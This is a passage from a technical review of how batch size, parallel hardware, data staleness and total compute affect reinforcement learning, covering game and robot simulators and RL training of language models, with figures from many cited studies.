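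Stooke and Abbeel ran PPO with more parallel copies without enlarging the batch. PPO normally collected 256 time steps from each of 8 copies. They collected as few as 4 from each of 512, which kept the batch at 2,048 time steps, and learning still succeeded. Extra machines can therefore shorten each update as well as reduce the number of updates, although a batch of fixed size eventually leaves too little work for each machine.

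Running more copies of a game is useful only if their experience differs. Some of the policy-gradient runs with many copies failed almost immediately because every copy began in the same situation, which produced large but misleading gradients. Starting each copy with a random number of random actions solved the problem.

### Thousands of simulated robots

Newer simulators run thousands of robots on one GPU. *Isaac Gym* (2021) introduced one of these simulators and used it to train a simulated robot hand to turn a cube. Training took about 1 hour with 16,384 copies of the task, compared with about 14 hours with 256. With 64 times as many copies, training was roughly 17 times faster. The extra copies mostly make better use of the same GPU, so this is not a speedup from adding hardware.

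In *SAPG*, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) found a limit to this approach. They trained simulated arms and hands to lift, throw and turn objects, and increased PPO's batch in proportion to the number of copies. Past a certain batch size, PPO's final performance stopped improving, at a level well below what another algorithm achieved.

Their explanation is that the copies generate nearly duplicate data. The policy chooses each joint movement from a bell curve, so most actions are close to the average, and thousands of robots do almost the same thing. More copies still reduce the noise in the gradient, but they rarely add anything new to the training data.

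Singla and colleagues' algorithm, SAPG, instead divides the robots among several policies. One policy, the leader, learns from its own experience and an equal amount of the others', corrected for how likely the leader was to take each action. The other policies learn only from their own experience, so they keep exploring differently. The table shows the average number of successes per episode after 20 billion time steps, with 24,576 robots in every case. DexPBT, an earlier method, also trains six policies but does not share experience between them. It regularly replaces the worst policies with copies of the best and randomly changes their settings.

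| Task | PPO | DexPBT | SAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object to a target | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Throwing an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Turning an object | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |
| Turning an object with two arms | 1.7 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

Sharing varied experience seems to help, since SAPG beat DexPBT on all four tasks. Performance fell significantly when every policy learned from all the others, possibly because the policies became too similar. SAPG also visited a wider range of situations than PPO.

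But duplicate data may not be the only reason PPO plateaued. DexPBT achieved most of the improvement in the lifting task without sharing any experience, so PPO's settings may have been poor for that task. The PPO runs also adjusted the learning rate automatically to keep the policy change at each update within a limit. This limit was the same at every batch size, so updates could not get much larger as the batch grew. Testing larger batches with a looser limit would show how much of the plateau this explains.

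*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAPG as state of the art.

### Why value-based methods often prefer smaller batches

Value-based methods train a network to predict future reward. The correct prediction is normally unknown, so the program builds a target from the reward the agent received and the network's own prediction for the next situation, which usually comes from a delayed copy of the network. The targets therefore change as the network learns. The difference between a prediction and its target is called the temporal-difference (TD) error.

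The program stores past experience in a replay buffer and draws each batch from it. If it makes σ updates per new time step and each update uses B stored time steps, it uses every time step about σ × B times. With a batch of 512 and one update per new time step, that is about 512 times, whereas reusing data just two or three times slowed OpenAI Five's training.

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* found a best batch size, at which the agent needed the least new experience to reach a target score. Larger batches required more experience, contrary to the noise theory. At a fixed number of updates per time step (σ), updates are proportional to new time steps, so the theory predicts that increasing the batch size should reduce both until the reductions level off. The best batch size was smaller when the program made more updates per time step. On a simulated running task, the fitted rule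 gives a best batch size of 560 for one update per time step and 208 for eight.

The researchers attribute this mainly to overfitting. The network learns to predict values well for the stored experience, but not for the situations the latest policy reaches. They measured overfitting by comparing the TD error on random samples from the buffer with the error on the 16 newest time steps. The gap grew with more updates per time step and shrank with smaller batches. A gradient measured on the buffer contains no information about this gap, which helps explain why the noise scale did not predict the best batch size.

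However, reuse alone does not determine the limit. If it did, eight times as many updates per time step would require a batch one eighth the size, or 70 in the running task. The best batch was 208, so each time step was used about three times as often as before.

The best learning rate also differed from what the noise theory predicts. It had almost no correlation with the best batch size, but it fell as σ rose. Many large updates towards temporary targets can leave a network less able to fit later ones, which is called plasticity loss. High learning rates made the parameters grow, which earlier work had associated with plasticity loss.

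### Poor targets and network size

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied how network size affects the best batch size. They trained networks of five widths to control simulated bodies, with batch sizes from 4 to 4,096 and one to eight updates per time step. They kept the learning rate fixed because preliminary experiments suggested that it mattered less than the batch size.

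On a task where a humanoid robot learns to crawl, larger batches reduced the TD error on training data for every network, but for small networks they eventually increased the error on held-out data. Larger networks could use larger batches before this happened. With eight updates per time step, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes. Under the noise theory, network size should hardly affect it when performance is equal.

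Fu and colleagues suspected that poor targets were the cause. A small network cannot easily change its prediction for one situation without affecting others, so its targets are often wrong. A large batch makes each update follow those targets more precisely, so the network learns their errors more efficiently. The noise in a small batch partly prevents this.

To test the idea, they trained a second network to predict the first network's targets without influencing them. Even a large second network had a high held-out error if the first network was small, whereas fairly small second networks could learn a large first network's targets well. So the overfitting came mainly from poor targets, and less from the capacity of the network fitting them.

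In practice, the batch size can differ somewhat from the best value without greatly increasing the experience the agent needs. The table shows the increase for other batch sizes, averaged over network widths and values of σ.

| Batch size relative to the best | Extra experience needed |
|---|---|
| One sixteenth to one eighth | 52% |
| One quarter to one half | 26% |
| 2 to 4 times | 18% |
| 8 to 16 times | 30% |

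Each comparison held the number of updates per time step fixed, so training with too large a batch also took more updates, contrary to the noise theory.

### Small batches on Atari

*Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro, 2023) tested smaller batches on QR-DQN, a value-based method that predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. A batch of 8 gave significantly better scores than the usual 32 on 38 of 60 Atari games. It also reduced running time by 29%, since each update processed less data and the number of updates per time step stayed the same.

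On a set of 20 games, no learning rate tested with a batch size of 32 matched the results of batch sizes 8 or 16, so the standard learning rate does not explain the larger batch's worse results. Small batches also helped on games where rewards are hard to find, even without the usual random actions, so noisy updates may encourage exploration.

Plain DQN, the original deep value-based method for Atari, did not improve with smaller batches, but it did when trained with three-step targets. Multi-step targets add up several actual rewards before using the network's prediction. They depend on a longer sequence of actions chosen by an older policy, so they vary more and can become outdated, but the experiments do not establish why this favours small batches.

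The team also split each batch of 32 into four updates of 8. This gave the noisier gradients of a small batch while using each stored time step just as often. It produced no consistent improvement, which suggests that lower reuse may be an important part of the benefit of small batches, although the four updates also changed the parameters more often.

### Larger batches with the same reuse

These results do not rule out using parallel hardware for value-based methods. The studies of small batches kept the number of updates per time step fixed, so training with a larger batch reused each time step more often. To finish training sooner, a developer would instead enlarge the batch and make proportionally fewer updates. Stooke and Abbeel did this in their Atari experiments, using each time step eight times on average at every batch size.

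With this adjustment, DQN learned consistently with batches from 32 to 512, so it needed up to 16 times fewer updates for the same experience. Beyond 512, the researchers could not find one learning rate that worked well in all their test games. Categorical DQN, which, like QR-DQN, predicts a distribution of rewards, scored equally well with batches of up to 2,048, though it learned more slowly in one game.

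They then tested whether worse exploration or too few updates caused the limit. On Breakout, a DQN agent with a batch of 2,048 eventually matched one with a batch of 64 but needed more experience. They trained a second network on each agent's experience, using the other agent's batch size. The small-batch network kept pace with the large-batch agent that supplied its data. The large-batch network learned nothing from the small-batch agent's data, even though the small-batch agent had learned from the same experience.

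The problem was therefore mainly in the updates. Stooke and Abbeel think the large-batch network made too few updates to follow the rapidly changing targets early in training. The noise theory predicts that cutting the number of updates too far will hurt, but it assumes a fixed target, so we cannot use the noise scale to work out how many updates a changing target requires.

For policy-gradient methods, the theory is a reasonable guide as long as the copies produce varied experience and the algorithm can take longer steps with larger batches. In value-based learning, the quality and movement of the targets can make larger batches stop helping sooner. Extra hardware may be more useful for a larger network, whose calculations can run in parallel, than for a larger batch. In Fu and colleagues' tests, putting all additional compute into a larger network required 11% more experience than the best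 combination of network size and updates per time step. Putting it all into more updates required 26% more, and those updates would also have to run in sequence.

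## Experiments with language models

Developers train language models with policy-gradient methods similar to the one used to train OpenAI Five. Each action is a token, and a rollout is a complete answer. Given a mathematics problem, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program samples one according to those probabilities. This repeats, often thousands of times, until the answer is complete. A checking program then gives a reward, typically 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

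A pretrained language model can already write, so it usually solves some problems from the start, and rewards are less sparse than in Dota. There is also no game to simulate, so nearly all the compute used to gather experience goes to running the network. Each token depends on the ones before it, so extra machines do little to shorten the time it takes to write a single answer.

Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has no critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program compares them with one another:

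advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient.

The batch size in GRPO is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of answers per prompt. Li and colleagues at Tencent checked that this product is the right measure. Training with 128 prompts and 8 answers each gave similar learning curves, and gradients of similar length, to training with 64 prompts and 16 answers each. Two batches of twice that size, also divided differently between prompts and answers, were similar to each other in both respects.

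### Larger batches on the same machines

This check was part of the fixed-hardware AIME experiments introduced in the first section. The Tencent team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 4,853 mathematics problems, excluding those it always or never solved. They varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, with eight answers to each, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The target was an average score of 77% over 32 attempts at each AIME question.

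| Prompts per update | Updates to target | Answers needed, relative to 128 prompts | Answers per hour, relative to 128 prompts | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 14.0 |
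| 256, learning rate not raised | 100 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 16.9 |

The time to reach a target is the number of answers needed divided by the number processed per hour. A larger batch therefore saves time only if throughput grows by a larger factor than the number of answers needed. Increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 prompts raised throughput by 41% and left the number of answers unchanged, so training took 29% less time. Compared with 128 prompts, a batch of 2,048 raised throughput by 30% but required 60% more answers, so training took 23% longer.

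In the last row, the learning rate stayed the same when the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts. Training then required 1.67 times as many answers and took 42% longer, despite the higher throughput. Berner and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed in the Dota experiment, where each doubling of the batch took about 1.47 times as many samples. This similarity makes it more plausible that the fixed learning rate explains much of Dota's sublinear speedup, though the two tasks have little else in common.

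Some of these figures are approximate because the runs were evaluated only at intervals. The run with 256 prompts was counted as finished at 76.7%, just short of the 77% target. If it needed 80 updates, the top of the reported range, it took about 12.7 hours and was no faster than the run with 128. The run with 2,048 prompts was counted as finished at 79.6%, so it had probably passed 77% earlier. But to match the run with 1,024 prompts, it would have had to reach the target by its sixth update instead of its twelfth.

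The update counts suggest how much adding machines might help, although the experiment did not measure this. If eight times as many GPUs had processed the batch of 1,024 prompts, and each update had taken as long as it did with 128 prompts, the model would have reached the target in one-eighth of the time. With 32 times as many GPUs and 4,096 prompts, training would have been 20 times faster. Both speedups are far better than OpenAI Five's 2.5 times for an eightfold increase.

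The team found a similar pattern with PPO on an internal model. Learning per answer was about the same for batches of 256 to 2,048 answers, but worse at 4,096. The policy's gradients shrank as the batch grew, as expected when averaging removes noise, but the critic's gradients barely changed. The critic may therefore have a different critical batch size from the policy, but the team did not measure this.

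### Why generation gains from larger batches

To generate the next token, a GPU has to read the network's parameters from its memory. When it is generating only a few answers at once, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor is idle much of the time. The GPU reads the parameters once for all the answers in progress, so generating more answers at once takes only slightly longer.

Training on finished answers, by contrast, keeps the GPU busy even when the batch is small, because all the tokens are already there and the GPU can process them in parallel. Training on twice as many answers therefore takes about twice as long.

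The Tencent measurements show both effects. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts increased the time to collect the answers by 53% and the time to compute the update by 106%, from 101 to 209 seconds. In the PPO runs, quadrupling the batch from 256 to 1,024 answers raised collection time only from 39 to 68 seconds, so the system collected answers 2.29 times as fast.

Li and colleagues model the collection time as a fixed time per batch plus a time per answer. Their two PPO measurements imply a fixed time of about 29 seconds, plus 0.04 seconds per answer. With those values, increasing the batch size beyond 256 could make collection at most about four times as fast per answer. Memory may limit the speedup further, because the GPU has to store intermediate results for every unfinished answer.

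On fixed hardware, the fastest batch size depends on both the critical batch size and the point where throughput levels off. In the AIME runs, throughput had nearly levelled off by 512 prompts, before learning per answer began to decline. With other models or hardware, throughput might still be rising well past the critical batch size. The fastest batch size could then be one large enough that some answers are wasted.

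### More machines and older data

Even if every answer is equally useful, adding GPUs doesn't necessarily shorten each update. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, separate the speed of learning into two factors:

improvement per hour = improvement per answer × answers per hour

In a conventional system, all the GPUs write answers, then all of them train. If the batch is 1,024 answers, each of 16 GPUs writes 64 at once, but each of 128 GPUs writes only 8 and still reads all the parameters just as often. Piché and colleagues found that the throughput of one GPU running a model with 7 billion parameters rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. A GPU writing 8 therefore does only a small fraction of the work it could. All the GPUs also have to wait for the longest answer to finish before they can train.

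Increasing the batch size along with the number of GPUs avoids the first problem, up to the critical batch size. A common alternative is to generate enough answers for several updates at once, but the later updates then use answers from an outdated policy. In the experiments with batches of 1,024, generating answers for 8 or 16 updates at a time did not noticeably reduce learning per answer. With 32 updates at a time, learning was slower and unstable, and with 64, training failed.

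PipelineRL instead uses some GPUs to generate answers and others to train the model, and both groups run continuously. After each update, the generating GPUs pause briefly to receive the new parameters, then continue their unfinished answers. One answer may therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model, and the earliest tokens are the most out of date.

With 128 GPUs, this system reached a given reward about twice as fast as the conventional system, which generated answers for 32 updates at a time. The factor of two is approximate because the researchers estimated the conventional system's throughput partly from measurements on fewer GPUs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the OLMo family, says the same technique increased throughput by up to four times on the same hardware without reducing accuracy.

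Adding machines still makes the data staler. The maximum staleness, counted in updates, is roughly the time needed to generate the longest answer divided by the time per update. If twice as many GPUs process the same batch, each update takes half as long, so the earliest tokens in that answer are twice as many updates old. If the batch doubles too, the time per update and the staleness stay the same. Large batches therefore have an advantage unrelated to gradient noise. In one of Piché and colleagues' calculations for 128 GPUs, increasing the batch from 128 to 2,048 answers reduces the maximum staleness from 133 updates to about 8.

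#### How much staleness training can tolerate

OpenAI Five learned noticeably more slowly when its data were about 256 updates old. The effect of old data depends on how far the policy has moved since they were generated, and therefore on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both while training small Llama models, sending new parameters to the copy that wrote answers only after a fixed number of updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the largest stable learning rate, which may cancel much of the gain in throughput.

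In runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was also roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse until after the experiment ends, without making training stable. *Stale but Stable* (2026) shows how misleading a short experiment could be. A model trained on data up to eight versions old peaked at a score of about 0.34, compared with about 0.30 for one trained on data one version old, but the score of the model trained on older data had fallen to 0.14 by step 449.

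This limit may also apply to large batches. With Adam, quadrupling the batch size calls for doubling the learning rate. Under Song and colleagues' rule, that would halve the number of updates allowed between synchronizations. However, they did not vary the batch size, and a larger batch might itself make training more stable.

Some developers keep staleness very low. The system that trained the model described in *Motif 3* (2026) discarded answers that were more than one update old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but even an answer that goes straight to the trainer is somewhat stale if the model was updated many times while writing it.

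### ScaleRL and the effect of batch size on the ceiling

The Tencent runs stopped after at most about 200,000 answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a much longer study, suggests that the batch size that reaches a moderate score fastest may not be the one that reaches the highest score. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The best choices were combined into a recipe called ScaleRL, which uses PipelineRL with data up to eight updates old.

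They measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. To describe how it grew with compute, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b determines how steeply the curve rises. With ScaleRL's usual b of 1.92, for example, the model makes about 93% of its total gain by four times C_mid.

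The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same part of the run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, while the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65.

The paper gives these fitted values for three batch sizes.

| Batch size | C_mid, in GPU-hours | b | Ceiling A |
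|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

The paper uses inconsistent units for batch size. It describes the largest batch as 2,048 prompts, but the batch of 768 consists of 48 prompts with 16 answers each. It also describes the larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which is about right if 2,048 and 768 both count answers.

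The largest batch learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. According to the fitted curves, if the pass rate was 0.25 before training, the batch of 2,048 needs 3.9 times as much compute as the batch of 768 to reach 0.50, and 2.3 times as much to reach 0.60, but the smaller batch never gets past 0.61.

The noise-scale model cannot produce this result. In its trade-off curve, a larger batch can reduce the number of updates needed to reach a target, but never the number of samples. If compute is proportional to the number of samples, the small batch should stay ahead at every level of compute, although the gap may become negligible.

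The trade-off model also doesn't explain how slow the large-batch run was early on. That run needed 4.3 times as much compute to make half of its total gain as the small-batch run needed to make half of its own. According to the trade-off curve, a batch 2.7 times as large should need at most 2.7 times as many samples to reach the same target. Part of the discrepancy may be because the language model wrote longer answers in the large-batch run, so each answer took more compute. The large-batch run also gained more in total, so half of its gain was a slightly higher target.

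#### How strong the evidence is

The difference in ceilings, 0.035, is not much larger than the uncertainty. Three identical runs with a batch size of 768 had ceilings within 0.015 of their average, and the researchers adopted an error margin of 0.02. Errors of that size in opposite directions could account for the whole difference. Batch sizes of 512 and 768 had practically the same ceiling, so the evidence for the claim comes mainly from a single batch size, the largest.

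The fitted curves cross somewhere between 30,000 and 57,000 GPU-hours if the pass rate before training was between 0.4 and 0. The three identical runs with the smaller batch lasted only 16,000 GPU-hours, so the ceiling for that batch size is probably an extrapolation. The same type of curve had predicted other runs well, but only up to about 2.8 times the compute used to fit it.

Scores on outside benchmarks provide some independent support. With smaller batches, these scores stopped improving even while the pass rate on the held-out problems continued to rise. They kept improving with the large batch, which also scored much higher on AIME throughout training.

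The comparison does not show how much time extra machines would save. With the 80 GPUs that Khatri and colleagues normally used per run, 100,000 GPU-hours take about 52 days. A larger batch slows the early part of training.

### Possible reasons for the higher ceiling

One possible reason is the learning rate. Khatri and colleagues list a single constant value and do not mention adjusting it for the larger batch. If the step size stays fixed, the quadratic formula behind the noise-scale model predicts a different ceiling for each batch size. Near the end of training, the true gradient is small, and progress stops when the harm from noise equals the gain from moving downhill:

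|G|² ≈ ½ ε tr(HΣ)/B

With a larger batch, the true gradient can become smaller before this happens, so the model gets closer to the optimum. Adam's steps lengthen automatically as the batch grows, so the advantage is proportional to √B instead of B. If this is the reason, lowering the learning rate late in training would raise the small batch's ceiling without extra machines. The same reason would also explain why the Tencent runs showed no benefit of this kind, since they used retuned learning rates and ended long before any ceiling.

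Training with a small batch can also fail late in the run. In *Two Clocks*, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Toronto trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using batches of 512 to 8,192 answers, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. At the middle learning rate, the batch of 4,096 needed 1.7 times as many answers as the batch of 512 to reach 15% accuracy. But the larger batch finished with higher accuracy, because the small-batch runs declined or collapsed towards the end. At each of the two higher learning rates, one of the two small-batch runs finished below 5%.

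The proposed explanation is that training fails once the policy drifts a certain distance. Square-root scaling keeps the drift per answer the same at every batch size, so without clipping, training failed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers with both large and small batches. Clipping delayed failure by a factor of about two at batch size 512 and four at 4,096. The larger batch takes longer steps, so more of its changes reach the clipping limit.

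This suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it before training fails. In the experiments, such a schedule nearly matched the best fixed-batch result. Such failures probably do not explain ScaleRL's ceilings, because its runs with the smaller batch remained stable and it does not use PPO's form of clipping.

A larger batch might also help the model keep exploring. Researchers often measure exploration by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. Khatri and colleagues found that entropy fell at almost the same rate per update with batches of 768 and 2,048, and concluded that higher entropy did not explain the larger batch's better results. But each update with the larger batch used 2.7 times as many answers, so the model lost less entropy for the same number of answers. It may therefore have had more chances to find new solutions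 before its answers became too similar.

Finally, only some of the answers in a batch are useful. As the model improves, there are more prompts that it solves on every attempt, and its answers to these add nothing to the gradient. Other answers are cut off because they are too long. At a batch size of 768, cutting off 10–15% of answers typically made training unstable. At 2,048, training remained stable with up to about 7% cut off, which Khatri and colleagues attribute to the number of usable answers that remained. None of these explanations has been tested in a controlled experiment. The obvious first test would be to repeat the comparison with the learning rate tuned for each batch size.

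### More answers to each problem

A developer can enlarge the batch by adding prompts or by having the model write more answers to each one. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second option on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. Training continued with either 16 or 512 answers per prompt. The 512-answer run used fewer prompts per round, so the batch grew only eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536 answers. The learning rate was raised in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Both runs used 64 GPUs.

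| Answers per prompt | Additional rounds | Hours | Mathematics score | Code score | Reasoning-puzzle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 answers per prompt, the model did better on all three sets of tests in less time. The improvement was small but statistically significant. After about 140 hours of training in each run, it averaged a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 test problems.

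Much of the gain may come from training on more usable answers in the same time. The system discarded prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong, which is less likely to happen with a larger group of answers. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including a correct one, and a group of 512 has a chance of over 99%. The share of answers that the system kept rose from 41% to 62%. Generation was also almost twice as fast, for the reason the Tencent team found. Together, these effects gave the larger batch about 2.2 times as many usable answers per hour of training.

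Liu and colleagues also propose a theoretical reason. An update changes the probabilities of tokens that the model did not sample, and this can make some correct ones less likely. Drawing more samples leaves fewer tokens out, which reduces this effect. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, no correct token lost probability when the samples were very large. The derivation considerably simplifies the task of writing a long answer, because it covers a single update and treats each token as right or wrong by itself.

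For a fixed batch size, however, writing more answers to fewer problems does not produce more correct answers on average. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of answers fixed, and the learning curves hardly changed. They did not test numbers as high as 512, and Liu and colleagues did not test any between 16 and 512. The BroRL comparison also changed the total batch size, so it cannot show whether its gains came from the extra answers per problem or from the larger batch.

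## How performance grows with total training compute

Measuring how much performance improves with total training compute requires comparing different scores, rather than timing how soon a run reaches a fixed score. The same improvement can look large on one scoring scale and negligible on another.

### The choice of yardstick

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by self-play and uses a neural network to guide its search for each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised an agent's Elo rating by about 500 points until play was nearly perfect. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1.

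| Training compute | Elo gain | Odds of beating the original agent | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 500 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 100 times | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

The second tenfold increase adds as many Elo points as the first and multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, but it barely changes the share of games won. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar behaviour in Connect Four and Pentago. They pointed out that when a rating rises with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute. A language model's pass rate behaves more like the share of games won, and Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve flattens near its ceiling.

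Points in a video game can be even less regular. In StarPilot, a shooting game from the Procgen set, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only a little more skill to average 15 or 20. A plot of points against compute therefore partly reflects how the game awards points.

### Intrinsic performance

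Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoid this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to reach the same average return with a network of any size in the same family. Suppose it takes at least 100 units of compute to train an agent that averages 15 points in StarPilot. Any agent that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 100, even if its network was an inefficient size and took 300 units to train.

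On this scale, learning curves from networks of different sizes followed one formula:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, and E is the number of environment interactions, or samples. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to each environment. The first term on the right is the shortfall caused by a small network, and the second is the shortfall caused by limited experience. If one term is negligible, intrinsic performance grows as a power law in the other term's variable, N or E.

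If compute C is proportional to N × E, there is a best way to divide it between the two:

best N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

The researchers trained networks of many sizes with PPO or PPG on three Procgen games, one-on-one Dota, and an artificial task built from the MNIST digits.

| Environment | Interactions per run | Exponent for the best network size |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot | 200 million | 0.40–0.65 |
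| One-on-one Dota | 13.6–82.6 billion | 0.76 |
| Labelling digits | 34 million | 0.66–0.80 |

With an exponent of 0.76, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a network 5.8 times as large on 1.7 times as much experience. At a constant batch size, that takes only 1.7 times as many updates. With an exponent of 0.5, which Hoffmann and colleagues measured for text prediction, network size and experience would each grow 3.2 times. Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere. They did not run a separate learning-rate schedule for every budget, which can distort the exponents, and they had only one run per network size in Dota.

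A fixed batch size could also have distorted these curves by wasting samples early in training, understating the performance small budgets can achieve. In the Procgen and digit experiments, the researchers therefore increased the batch size during training, or lowered the learning rate to similar effect. They found a schedule with a program that repeatedly tried doubling the batch size in StarPilot and kept the change if it helped. The resulting batch size grew roughly as the number of interactions to the power 0.84. On several other Procgen games, this schedule beat the usual fixed batch size at the start and end of training, but sometimes did worse in the middle.

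#### What more compute bought in CoinRun and Dota

Intrinsic performance can be used to decide how to divide a compute budget, but it doesn't measure how much better an agent plays as the budget grows. By definition, the most efficient agent for a given budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget, so ten times the compute always produces ten times the intrinsic performance.

For two of the games, the researchers found an ordinary measure that also varied smoothly with compute. In CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.40 in one difficulty mode and −0.48 in the other, although the two exponents are swapped between the paper's text and its appendix. Ten times the compute reduced failures per success by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

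In Dota, the fitted curve gives about 5.3 TrueSkill points for each tenfold increase in training compute. These points are on a different scale from OpenAI Five's. The strongest agents scored below the curve, perhaps because this family of networks has a maximum skill. Fitting two formulas that include a maximum gave estimates of 35 and 54 points for it, so the data could not determine how much more the agents would improve with additional compute.

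### Longer horizons

The amount of training a network needed differed much more between tasks than the exponents did. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota as on labelling digits. Hilton and colleagues suspected that a major reason was the horizon, which is how far into the future the consequences of an action are counted during training.

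They used the digit task to isolate this effect. At each time step, the network sees a random digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly. The answer has no influence on later digits, but the researchers could make the program credit it with later rewards anyway. The horizon length h is roughly the number of time steps whose rewards count. Rewards for later digits only add noise, and the theory gives

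covariance of the gradient ≈ Σ + Π (h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and the term with Π is the noise from crediting an answer with unrelated rewards. The Π term is zero at a horizon of 1 and grows in proportion to h at long horizons.

Multiplying the batch size by the same factor as the variance cancels the extra noise. The number of samples needed to reach a target should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. A hypothetical task might need 1 million samples plus 20,000 for each step of the horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 would then raise the total from 1.2 million to 3 million, while lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the total nearly tenfold, from 21 million to 201 million. But if the batch grows with the noise, the number of updates stays the same, so a longer horizon can require more total compute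 without making training take longer.

The experiments covered horizons from 1 to 256. The number of interactions needed to label 99% of digits correctly followed the predicted straight line closely, though less well for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the number of interactions needed, perhaps because the settings were poorly tuned.

Hilton and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon mostly changes the scaling law's coefficient, which sets how much compute goes with a given network size, and not its exponent. Their fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at 256, but they attribute this to measurement error, because the larger networks had not trained long enough at long horizons to reach the efficient frontier. According to the fitted equations, the 256-fold increase in horizon raised the compute suited to a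 million-parameter network only about fivefold, because a substantial part of that compute did not depend on the horizon.

Jones found a comparable pattern in Hex. Playing equally well on a larger board takes more compute, but each tenfold increase in compute adds the same rating regardless of board size. This suggests that a developer could measure the slope on easy versions of a task that take little compute. But the digit task is a much weaker guide to real long tasks, because the network is always given the right problems and never has to discover a strategy.

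### Compute in training and compute at play

A Hex agent can also play better by searching more positions before each move. Jones found that an agent trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. A developer who expects the agent to play many games should therefore use more compute for training, because training happens only once.

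Language models have a similar trade-off, since a trained model can use more compute when it runs, called inference compute, to write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used this trade-off to argue that reinforcement learning scales poorly.

### Ord's argument

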